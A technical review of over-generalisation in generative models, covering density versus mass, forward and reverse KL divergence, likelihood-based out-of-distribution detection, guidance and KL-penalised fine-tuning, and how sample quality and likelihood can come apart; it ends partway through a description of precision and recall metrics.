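# Over-generalisation in generative models: plausible samples, density estimates and detectors

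## Two uses of a generative model

A generative model fits a probability distribution to a finite collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or audio clips. The examples come from a source whose distribution is unknown; for example, nobody has a formula for how probable a given photograph is among all the photographs people take. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a model distribution close enough to the unknown one to serve in its place, both for producing new examples and for computing how probable a given example is. An error that hardly matters for one use can ruin the other. One such error is over-generalisation, in which a model gives probability to things the source would never produce.

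The standard way to fit a generative model is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the likelihood, the probability or density that the model gives to data, as high as possible on the training examples. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, that a sufficiently flexible model with nothing to restrain it ends up putting all of its probability on the training examples. Such a model has the best possible likelihood on the training data but is useless, because it gives zero to every new example. A useful model therefore has to put some probability on things absent from the training set. According to *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019), regularisation, meaning restraints on the fit, controls how much probability goes to such things, and the model's architecture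 controls where it goes.

### Mass and density

Text consists of items from a finite vocabulary, so a model can give each possible string a probability. These probabilities, called masses, lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. On a continuous scale, any exact value has probability zero, so the model instead gives a density, which is probability per unit of length, area or volume. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a point is not a probability and must be integrated over a region to give one. A density can exceed 1. If all the probability lies evenly on an interval of length 0.0001, the density there is 10,000. Because mass also depends on the size of a region, a vast region of low density can hold most of the mass while a tiny region of very high density holds almost none.

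Digital images fall between the two cases, because their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 but many models treat them as continuous. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, warn that this can produce arbitrarily high likelihoods, since a model can place ever narrower spikes of density on the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value. The average log density of the noisy image is then at most the log of the probability that the model assigns to the small cube of values belonging to the original image. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of bits that a lossless compressor built on the model would need to store the image.

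### The model families

A density has to integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, but nobody can compute that integral directly for data with thousands of dimensions. Lai and colleagues present the main families of generative models as different ways to handle this problem.

An autoregressive model breaks an example into an ordered sequence and predicts each element from those before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives an exact likelihood, but generation is slow because the model produces one element at a time. Large language models are autoregressive.

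A normalizing flow turns simple random noise into data through an invertible function. Running the function backwards from an input and correcting for how much it stretches or squeezes space gives the model's exact density at that input.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, with a decoder, which turns codes back into data. Computing the exact likelihood would require summing over every possible code, so training maximises a computable lower bound on the likelihood.

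A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator network against a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones. It produces samples but no usable density. Duarte and colleagues add that a GAN's samples typically lie on a thin surface within the space of possible data, so almost every real example would have a likelihood of zero.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Training usually uses a lower bound on the likelihood, as with VAEs, but Duarte and colleagues note that a related differential equation gives the exact log-likelihood.

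*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) reports that autoregressive and diffusion models have become central for text and mixed media. Both can supply a density or a probability as well as samples, so the same trained model can often be used for both.

### Drawing samples and scoring inputs

A generative model can be used as a generator, to produce new examples, or as a density model, to give each input a number for how likely it is. Users of a generator see only the examples it produces, but a density model has to return a sensible number for any input, including inputs it would never generate.

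The main use of density estimates in this report is to detect unfamiliar inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A detector is a rule that flags an input as unfamiliar when its score passes a threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues trace this use of density to work by Bishop in 1994. The idea is that a classifier should decline to make a prediction when the input's density under a model of the training data is too low. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) still includes this approach in its benchmark on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where one detector flags recordings with a low likelihood under a generative model.

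A detector can wrongly flag a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other, which is normal for a detector in use.

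For the likelihood itself, the usual unit with images is bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of values in the input. Lower means more likely. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured 3.46 bits per dimension on photographs held back from training. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, 3,072 values in all, so this comes to about 10,600 bits a picture, against 24,576 for the raw file. The division by D makes differences look small. On pictures of this size, a gap of one bit per dimension corresponds to a ratio of 2 to the power 3,072 between the densities, and it was by about that margin that the same model rated photographs of house numbers as more likely than the photographs of animals and vehicles.

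### Over-generalisation and the two divergences

A generative model over-generalises when it gives probability or high density to inputs that the true source would never, or almost never, produce. Ordinary generalisation is different, and necessary: the model has to give probability to real examples that were not in its training data. The opposite fault to over-generalisation is mode dropping, in which the model leaves out whole kinds of real example (a mode is a peak, or cluster, in the distribution).

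*Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026) fitted a likelihood-trained network to simulated data about a phase transition in nuclear matter, where the true distribution has two separate peaks. The network recovered both peaks but added an artificial bridge of probability between them. The results looked the same by eye with other sizes of network and training set.

Two formulas help to explain why this happens. Write P for the source, with density p, and Q for the model, with density q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and it has two directions:

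Forward KL: KL(P||Q) = ∫ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] dx

Reverse KL: KL(Q||P) = ∫ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] dx

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Both divergences are zero when the model matches the source and positive otherwise.

Forward KL equals the average of −ln q(x) over real data, minus the entropy of the source. The model cannot affect that entropy, so minimising forward KL is the same as maximising likelihood, and it requires only examples. If the model gives zero density to a region where the source has mass, forward KL is infinite, so training pushes the model to cover everything in the data.

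Reverse KL is an average over the model's samples, and it becomes infinite when the model puts probability mass where the source has none. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, splits it into a term that is low when the model's samples are likely under the source and a term that rewards variety among them. Computing it requires evaluating the source distribution p at the model's samples, but p is unknown. Huszár therefore treats reverse KL as an ideal and looks for objectives that approximate it.

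With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising either direction of the KL divergence recovers the true source. The two directions give different results when the model cannot match the source, such as when a model with one peak has to fit a distribution with two. Forward KL then favours over-generalisation, while reverse KL favours mode dropping.

Forward KL does put a price on over-generalisation, because mass that goes astray is missing from the real data. Suppose a model copies the source exactly, except that it moves a share e of its mass to places where the source has none. Its density on real data is then (1 − e)p(x), the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/(1 − e) everywhere, and

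KL(P||Q) = −ln(1 − e)

For small e this is roughly e. Misplacing 1% of the mass gives 0.01 nats, and misplacing half of it gives 0.69. The formula does not depend on where the misplaced mass goes. Lucas and colleagues argue more generally that maximum likelihood measures how much mass leaves the data but not where it ends up.

### A sliver of stray mass

A small example shows how this can affect a detector. The source draws numbers uniformly from [0, 1], so its density is 1 on that interval and 0 elsewhere. The model spreads 0.999 of its mass uniformly over [0, 1] and the remaining 0.001 uniformly over [5, 5.0001].

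The forward KL is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats, which is close to perfect. As a generator, the model produces one wrong sample in a thousand, which many users could accept. But the stray mass sits on an interval only 0.0001 wide, so the density there is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, against 0.999 on real data. A density-based detector therefore rates the wrong inputs as about ten times more likely than real ones. The wrong inputs score −3.3 bits per dimension, compared with 0.001 for real data. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold strict enough to flag the interval also flags all the real data.

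Spreading the same mass over a wider interval changes the detector's performance completely and leaves the other figures where they were:

| Location of the stray mass | Density there | Forward KL (nats) | Wrong samples | AUROC on inputs from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 6] | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| [5, 5.01] | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| [5, 5.0001] | 10 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |

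The generator produces values in the sliver only with the probability the model assigns to it. A detector's inputs come from outside the model, so they can fall in the sliver more often than that. For example, a faulty sensor stuck at 5.00005 would send the detector only values from the sliver, and the detector would accept them all.

Reverse KL is infinite in all three rows because the source never produces a number above 1. If the source had even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a number in the sliver, with that probability spread evenly across it, reverse KL would drop to about 0.013 nats. That is about thirteen times the forward figure but still small, and the detector would fail just as badly.

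Maximum-likelihood training does not drive mass into slivers like these. The example shows only that a model can have them and still achieve a nearly perfect likelihood. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave similarly.

Researchers disagree about what standard a generative model should meet. Huszár holds that a model built to produce realistic samples should be penalised for implausible ones. Theis and colleagues reply, in effect, that the right standard depends on the application, and that compression, for example, requires a model to give sufficient probability to every plausible image. Some researchers want samples unlike the training data because they are looking for something new. Others set a hard requirement, such as code that compiles, and count every output that breaks it as a failure. For detectors, the original position was that unfamiliar inputs would have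 low density. Experiments have contradicted this, and there are two rival explanations. One is that density is the wrong score even when the model is exact, since, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) observes, regions of high density can lie outside the region that holds almost all of the probability mass. The other is that the fitted model's density differs from the true one. A more practical approach is to keep the generative model but correct its likelihood, or to score inputs by how well the model can reconstruct them. Safety-critical work raises the further question of how far anyone should rely on a generator or detector that has no independent check.

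## The case for judging a generator by its samples

Huszár's 2015 argument starts from a fault in autoregressive text models. During training, such a model predicts each word from the real words before it, but during generation it has to predict from its own earlier output. If it produces an unlikely word, the text so far no longer resembles anything in the training data, and the model often continues with what looks like a random string.

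Bengio and colleagues had proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy the same year. It mixes the model's own words into the text it trains on. Huszár analysed two-symbol sequences and found that the method trains the model towards the wrong distribution. When the model is always given its own first symbol, the real second symbol is unrelated to it. The best the model can do is ignore the first symbol and learn how common each symbol is in second place, and more data doesn't change this. Huszár concluded that the deeper problem was maximum likelihood, which doesn't evaluate what the model generates.

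### An observer who sees only samples

Huszár's alternative objective describes a person who looks at a generated example and decides whether it could be real. It rests on two assumptions. One is that perceived quality depends on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the example. The other is that the observer has learned the true source P accurately. The generator Q should then make the average surprisal of its samples low:

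average surprisal = −E_Q[ln p(x)]

where E_Q means the average over samples from Q. This is the cross-entropy of P under samples from Q. Maximum likelihood minimises the same expression with P and Q exchanged.

Low surprisal is not enough, because a generator could achieve it by producing the single most probable example every time. Huszár therefore adds a reward for diversity, the entropy of Q, and the result is reverse KL:

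KL(Q||P) = −E_Q[ln p(x)] + E_Q[ln q(x)]

The last term is the entropy with its sign reversed, so minimising the sum keeps entropy high.

The observer judges samples one at a time and can't tell whether the generator ever produces anything else, so the diversity term has to be added separately, and its weight is a choice. With a weight of 1, the best possible generator is the source itself. With a weight of T, the best generator has a density proportional to p(x)^(1/T), where p is the source's density. When T is below 1, this generator puts more mass on probable examples and less on rare ones than the source does.

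### One Gaussian for two bumps

Suppose the source is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and the model is a single Gaussian. Forward KL is lowest when the model has the same mean and variance as the source. The mean is 0, and the variance is 10, which is the variance of each component (1) plus the squared distance from its centre to 0 (9). Reverse KL is lowest when the model almost exactly matches one of the two components.

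| Distribution | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Samples between −1 and 1 | Samples below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 24.8% | 50% |
| Gaussian, mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The wide Gaussian puts a quarter of its samples in the gap, where the source puts about 2%, and an observer would reject many of those samples. The narrow Gaussian's samples look right one by one, but they miss half of the source. Its reverse KL is 0.69 nats, roughly ln 2, which is the penalty for leaving out half the data. Its forward KL is twelve times as large.

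### Adversarial training as a stand-in

A finite dataset can't replace P in reverse KL. Treated as a distribution, the dataset has all its mass on the training examples. A smooth model almost never reproduces a training example exactly, so its samples fall where this distribution is zero. Reverse KL is therefore infinite for every smooth model, however good it is.

Huszár proposed to compare both distributions with a blend of the two, M = πP + (1 − π)Q, where π lies between 0 and 1:

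JS_π = π KL(P||M) + (1 − π) KL(Q||M)

This is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. The blend has mass wherever P or Q does, so neither term can be infinite. JS_π divided by π approaches forward KL as π approaches 0, and JS_π divided by 1 − π approaches reverse KL as π approaches 1. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, at π = ½, lies between these two limits.

A GAN can estimate this divergence from samples alone. The best possible discriminator, shown equal numbers of real and generated examples, outputs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which gives the ratio of the two densities without computing either. In the formula for the divergence, π is the share of real examples among those shown to the discriminator, so a larger share moves training towards reverse KL. The prose of Huszár's paper gives the opposite direction, but the formula implies this one. The method still depends on how the discriminator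 generalises, because one that memorised the training set could reject everything else.

Huszár recommended adversarial training for generators but did not test the altered ratio. He also acknowledged that it was unclear how to apply the method to discrete data such as text, where the generator cannot receive a gradient through its choice of word.

### Coverage and quality on CIFAR-10

Lucas and colleagues tried to train one model with both kinds of signal. They call training coverage-driven if it scores the model on real examples, as maximum likelihood does, and quality-driven if it scores the model's own samples.

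The GAN objective appears to contain both. With D(x) for the discriminator's output, the discriminator maximises

E_P[ln D(x)] + E_Q[ln(1 − D(x))]

and at its optimum this equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to constants. But the first average runs over real data and does not involve the generator. When the generator's parameters change and the discriminator stays fixed, only the second average moves. The generator therefore gets feedback only on samples it produces, which Lucas and colleagues offer as a reason why GANs drop modes. The argument fits practical training better than the ideal case. If the discriminator were perfect at every step, the same updates would follow the gradient of the whole divergence, including its coverage part.

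Their ablation on CIFAR-10 kept the generator networks similar and changed the training signal. It measured sample quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the inception score, and coverage in bits per dimension on held-out images. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image classifier, and lower is better. The inception score is higher when the classifier recognises the samples confidently and they fall into many classes.

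| Training | Bits per dimension | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GAN) | about 7.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| Coverage only (VAE) | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171.0 |
| Both, Gaussian decoder | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
| Coverage only, with invertible layers | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112.0 |
| Both, with invertible layers | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |

The GAN has no usable density, so its likelihood figure comes from adding noise to its output and training an extra network to compute a bound. Simply adding the maximum-likelihood and discriminator losses gave worse samples than the GAN's. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian decoder, which treats whatever the code does not capture as independent noise in each pixel. Maximum likelihood makes that noise large, which blurs the samples, while the discriminator pushes it towards zero. Their invertible layers let the model measure errors in a learned feature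 space instead, and the combined model then beat the GAN on samples and the VAE on likelihood. Its likelihood was still 0.4 bits per dimension worse than that of the same architecture trained by maximum likelihood alone.

A wider version reached an FID of 17.2 at 3.8 bits per dimension. Glow, a normalizing flow, had a better likelihood at 3.4 bits per dimension but a worse FID of 46.8. Theis and colleagues had already shown with a mixture model that a model can have a good likelihood and still produce poor samples.

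### Sharpening a model trained for coverage

Developers mostly achieve Huszár's goal differently with the autoregressive and diffusion models that have since become central. They train the models for coverage, then concentrate the output on the more probable or more highly rated part of what the models learned.

For text, the simplest tool is the sampling temperature T. The sampler raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This sharpens each word's distribution separately, which is not quite the same as sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Truncated sampling goes further and removes the least probable words. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable words needed to reach a set total probability, so a total of 0.9 would rule out the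 third word here.

Small tails matter because a text contains many words. If each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a mistake the model cannot recover from, about 63% of thousand-word texts will contain such a mistake.

Diffusion models use guidance. At each denoising step the model predicts the clean image twice, once with the prompt or class label (D₁) and once without it (D₀), and the sampler extrapolates from one to the other:

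D_w = D₀ + w(D₁ − D₀)

A scale w of 1 means no guidance. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the usual scale is 7.5.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, explain the need for guidance much as Huszár explained bad samples. Training heavily penalises a model for failing to represent rare kinds of image, but offers too few examples to learn them well. In a two-dimensional test with a tree-like source, their small unguided model scattered many points outside the branches. Guidance at w = 4 removed the strays but also emptied whole branches. Their alternative, autoguidance, replaces D₀ with a smaller or less-trained version of the same model. The weaker model tends to make the same errors, but larger, so moving away from it reduces them. In the test, autoguidance removed the strays without systematically losing any branch.

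In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that guidance does not sample from the sharpened distribution it was designed for, contrary to the usual account. They also proved, for simple sources, that if the model has any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside the source's support, which brings back the implausible samples that sharpening was meant to remove. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) found that the published guidance scale for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium makes the model's predictions of the clean image less accurate at every step, with up to four times the error. They argue that guidance works by restoring variance, because a model trained to predict an average makes predictions that vary less than real images. A formula based on this gives a scale of 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to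 the 7.5 that people had chosen by hand.

### The cost in variety for images

Guidance usually reduces variety, whatever the mechanism. *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports results with and without guidance for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that resemble generated ones.

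| What the model generates | FID, without → with guidance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE codes | 5.49 → 2.32 | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.66 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-VAE codes | 4.94 → 1.50 | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| DINOv3-L features | 1.56 → 1.04 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Pixels (PixNerd) | 20.37 → 4.17 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
| DINOv2-B features | 2.09 → 1.98 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.57 → 0.59 |

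Recall fell by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of the five cases. With DINOv2-B features, guidance instead slightly raised recall and lowered precision. These results use the guidance settings with the best FID, a measure that itself penalises lost variety, and users often choose stronger guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that recall and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set, both kept falling as the guidance scale rose from 3.5 to 7.5. *DIMCIM* (2025) measured how evenly text-to-image models vary the details that a prompt leaves open, and found less variation with stronger guidance and in larger models.

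Part of the correction can happen during training. He and colleagues train a model towards targets shifted slightly from each clean image, away from a weaker model's prediction. For SD-VAE codes, this lowered the unguided FID from 5.49 to 3.77 and raised precision from 0.71 to 0.73, while recall stayed at 0.66. Some of the gain from sharpening evidently comes from correcting underfitting, which need not reduce variety.

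### Preference training and the KL penalty

Language models usually go through a further stage in which developers train them to score well on a reward R. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check on the answer. A common objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model Q₀:

maximise E_Q[R(x)] − β KL(Q||Q₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a density proportional to q₀(x) exp(R(x)/β), which is the original model reweighted towards high reward. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, maximising this objective is the same as minimising reverse KL from the model to that reweighted target.

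The target here is the original model's distribution tilted by the reward, rather than the source of the training data. The obstacle that stopped Huszár is gone, because developers can compute both the reward and the original model's probability for any sample, and so know the target's density up to a constant. Forward KL is now the difficult direction because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out, it needs samples from the target.

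GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that how much variety the model keeps depends more on this target than on the direction of the divergence. If the original model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal solution at β = 0.001, a common setting, makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times more probable. If two correct answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities don't change, so an unusual correct answer remains unlikely compared with the usual one. A perfectly trained model would therefore show little variety.

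Other experiments do find that the direction of the KL penalty matters. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with a reverse-KL penalty led to a single style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty preserved several. With reverse KL or no penalty, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds also declined. These results are compatible with those of GX-Chen and colleagues, who describe the ideal solution, because the experiments describe models partway towards it. Having some penalty seems better for variety than having none. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a penalty, and that adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy.

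Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the total loss of output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings. The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final reasoning model (Think) and 0.11 in the final chat model (Instruct). The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

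Most of this loss came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reverse KL. Supervised fine-tuning is maximum-likelihood training on example answers, which pushes a model to cover its training data, so narrow data produce a narrow model. The Think model's examples came from just two other models, and it lost 62% of the base model's diversity during fine-tuning and only another 4% during preference training. The Instruct model, which had more varied examples, lost 38% during fine-tuning and 23% during preference training.

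Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57–64% on mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. In creative writing, where no answer is wrong, judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

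Lost variety also reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts at school mathematics problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was still far more accurate on a single attempt, at 93% against 56%.

### When the model can match the source

One objection to the whole argument is that the choice of divergence makes no difference once the model can match the source. Huszár accepts this. In the two-bump example, a model made of two Gaussians could match the source exactly, and minimising either divergence would lead to that match. In a similar comparison by GX-Chen and colleagues, the two divergences gave the familiar contrast with a single Gaussian, but a flexible model recovered both bumps under either one.

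How much the argument matters therefore depends on how imperfect current models are. For images, sharpening has helped less as models have improved. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. He and colleagues' best model scores 1.15 without guidance and 0.99 with it. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026), guidance improved a model that generates SD-VAE codes from 15.98 to 3.19, but a model that generates DINOv2 features did best without it.

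Making a model more flexible is not enough to prevent over-generalisation, because with finite data the likelihood still does not determine where the model places probability mass outside the training set. A signal based on samples can help with this.

Sharpening a perfect model would only move it away from the source, but developers might still do it because they do not always want to match the source. A language model that matched its training text exactly would repeat the mistakes people make in it, and rewarding correct answers is meant to remove those mistakes.

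## The case for covering all the data

Some uses of a generative model don't involve sampling from it. A lossless compressor, for example, has to store any real image it is given, and an image to which its model assigns almost no probability takes up an enormous file. The average number of extra bits per real image, compared with the best possible code, is exactly the forward KL in bits.

In the example with two bumps and one Gaussian, a compressor built on the narrow Gaussian saves one bit on each number from the bump it fits, because it never records which bump the number came from. It wastes about 25 bits on each number from the other bump. The average waste is 12 bits per number, compared with 0.7 for the wide Gaussian, which produces worse samples.

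Theis and colleagues contrast compression with some kinds of image reconstruction, where a single plausible example may be enough. Inpainting (filling in missing pixels) and classification come closer to compression, because the model starts from part of a real example and infers the rest:

p(missing | visible) = p(missing, visible) / p(visible)

If the model has dropped that kind of image, both quantities on the right are close to zero, and their ratio depends on the far tails of the distribution it learned.

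### Good samples with a poor likelihood

Theis and colleagues (2015) argue that sample quality and likelihood are largely independent when the data have many dimensions. Their first example is a lookup table that stores the training images and outputs one at random, with a little Gaussian noise added. If the noise is too faint to see, the samples look perfect. But the density is high only very close to the stored images, and a new image is never that close, so its likelihood is low.

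Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a new image typically differs from the nearest stored one by 20 levels in each dimension. Encoding the new image with the table then takes about 290 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for the raw file.

Comparing samples with their nearest neighbours in the training set is a common check for copying, but it catches only crude cases. When Theis and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 images by just two pixels, the nearest training image by pixel distance was sometimes no longer the original. A model that stores slightly shifted copies can therefore pass the check. People also can't tell from a page of samples that a model produces only a small fraction of all plausible images, because they can look at very few of the possible images. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, makes the same criticism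 of tests that ask people to tell generated images from real ones, which can favour a model that covers only part of the data.

On the other side, Gerhard and colleagues found in 2013 that models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. However, they used small image patches and tested only models trained to minimise forward KL. Theis and colleagues suggest that the correlation may disappear among models with different training objectives.

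### Good likelihood with poor samples

The second example, which Theis and colleagues take from van den Oord and Dambre, runs the other way. Let g be the density of a very good model and n that of a useless one, such as white noise, and mix them:

m(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)

This model produces noise 99% of the time. But the noise term can't be negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01 g(x) and

ln m(x) ≥ ln g(x) − ln 100

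The mixture therefore loses at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, on any image. The formula for stray mass, −ln(1 − e), gives the same figure when e is 0.99. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Differences between real models on such images can be thousands of nats.

The loss is small only relative to the size of the image. The same 6.6 bits would be 0.18 bits per dimension on a patch with 36 values, and 6.6 bits per dimension on a single number, which is a very bad score.

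If the lookup table replaces the noise, the model outputs realistic images at least 99% of the time and still loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood. Any density model can therefore be made to produce convincing samples without improving its density estimates.

### The noisy mixture as a classifier

Theis and colleagues then show that the mixture with noise can still work well in applications. Suppose both components also predict a label y for an image x. The mixture's prediction is

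α g(y | x) + (1 − α) n(y | x)

where α is the probability that x came from the good component:

α = σ(ln g(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99)

and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The noise starts with odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, which subtracts 4.6 from the sum inside the brackets. The image itself counts for far more. Glow scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs, and uniform noise scores 8, so with Glow as the good component a typical photograph adds about 9,700. α is then 1 for every practical purpose, and the mixture classifies almost exactly as the good model would.

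The same model can therefore be nearly useless as a generator and excellent as a classifier. Sampling selects a component by weight alone, so 99% of the samples are noise, whereas classification starts from a real image, which rules out the noise component. In inpainting, the visible pixels also rule it out if there are enough of them, but with only a few the noise could still dominate.

### A substitute that ranks k-means above real data

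For GANs and other models without a usable density, researchers long estimated the likelihood with Parzen windows. They drew samples from the model, usually 10,000, centred a small Gaussian on each, and measured the likelihood of test images under the resulting mixture. Theis and colleagues found that even for patches of 6 × 6 pixels, this method would need an infeasible number of samples to get close to the true value.

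The method also ranks models badly. These are some of the scores for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where higher should mean better:

| Source of the samples | Parzen estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| Diffusion model | 220 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment-matching network with autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means | 313 |

For the last row, Theis and colleagues grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster averages as samples. The true log-likelihood of this model is minus infinity, because it can produce only those 10,000 images. It probably scores best because averaging removes the quirks of individual digits, which leaves each average closer to a new digit than another real digit would be. Because the score ranks these blurred averages above real data, it is no guide to either use of a model.

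### Better samples or fewer kinds of sample

Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, answer Huszár in terms of precision and recall. A model that may drop modes can gain precision by giving up recall. Better samples might mean only that the model has moved along the same trade-off curve, and a weak model that covers few modes can look better than a strong one that covers them all. If training forbids mode dropping, recall stays full and any gain in precision is real progress.

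Li and Malik developed a training method for generators without an explicit density. Each round draws a pool of samples, finds the sample nearest to each real example, and adjusts the generator to bring the two closer. Every real example therefore has a sample moved towards it, whereas GAN training moves each sample towards the real data. Li and Malik proved that their method is equivalent to maximum likelihood under certain conditions.

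Several later methods build on this one. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts these methods, which cover the data by design, with the mode collapse documented in GANs and in diffusion models distilled to run in fewer steps. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) reports competitive FID and strong precision and recall for a version that generates an image in one step.

Li and Malik's guarantee ensures only that the model can produce something near each training example, not that it does so often. The mixture with 99% noise also has full recall in this sense, although it produces each kind of real image at a hundredth of the proper rate. Removing the noise would be real progress on their account, but it would barely change the likelihood.

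### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, gave the two terms a formal meaning for generative models. A model Q has precision α at recall β if both distributions contain a common part μ:

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P

Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here ν_P is what the model misses and ν_Q is what it wrongly adds. A model that reproduces one of two equal modes perfectly has precision 1 and recall 0.5. The noisy mixture has recall 1 and precision of about 0.01, so this measure reveals a fault that is hidden in the likelihood. It also distinguishes between models that have similar scores on a single-number metric. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs on MNIST with FIDs of 32 and 29. One generated realistic digits but omitted some, while the other generated poor digits that appeared to include all ten.

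In general the definition gives a whole curve of precision and recall values. Most later work reports just two numbers, which *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows to be estimates of the curve's extreme values. The usual method comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. It has four steps:

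1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each, and convert them to feature vectors with a pretrained image classifier.
2. Around each real vector, draw a sphere that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, with k = 3. Do the same for the generated vectors, using generated neighbours.
3. Precision is the share of generated vectors that fall inside at least one real sphere.
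4. Recall is the share of real vectors that fall inside at least one generated sphere.

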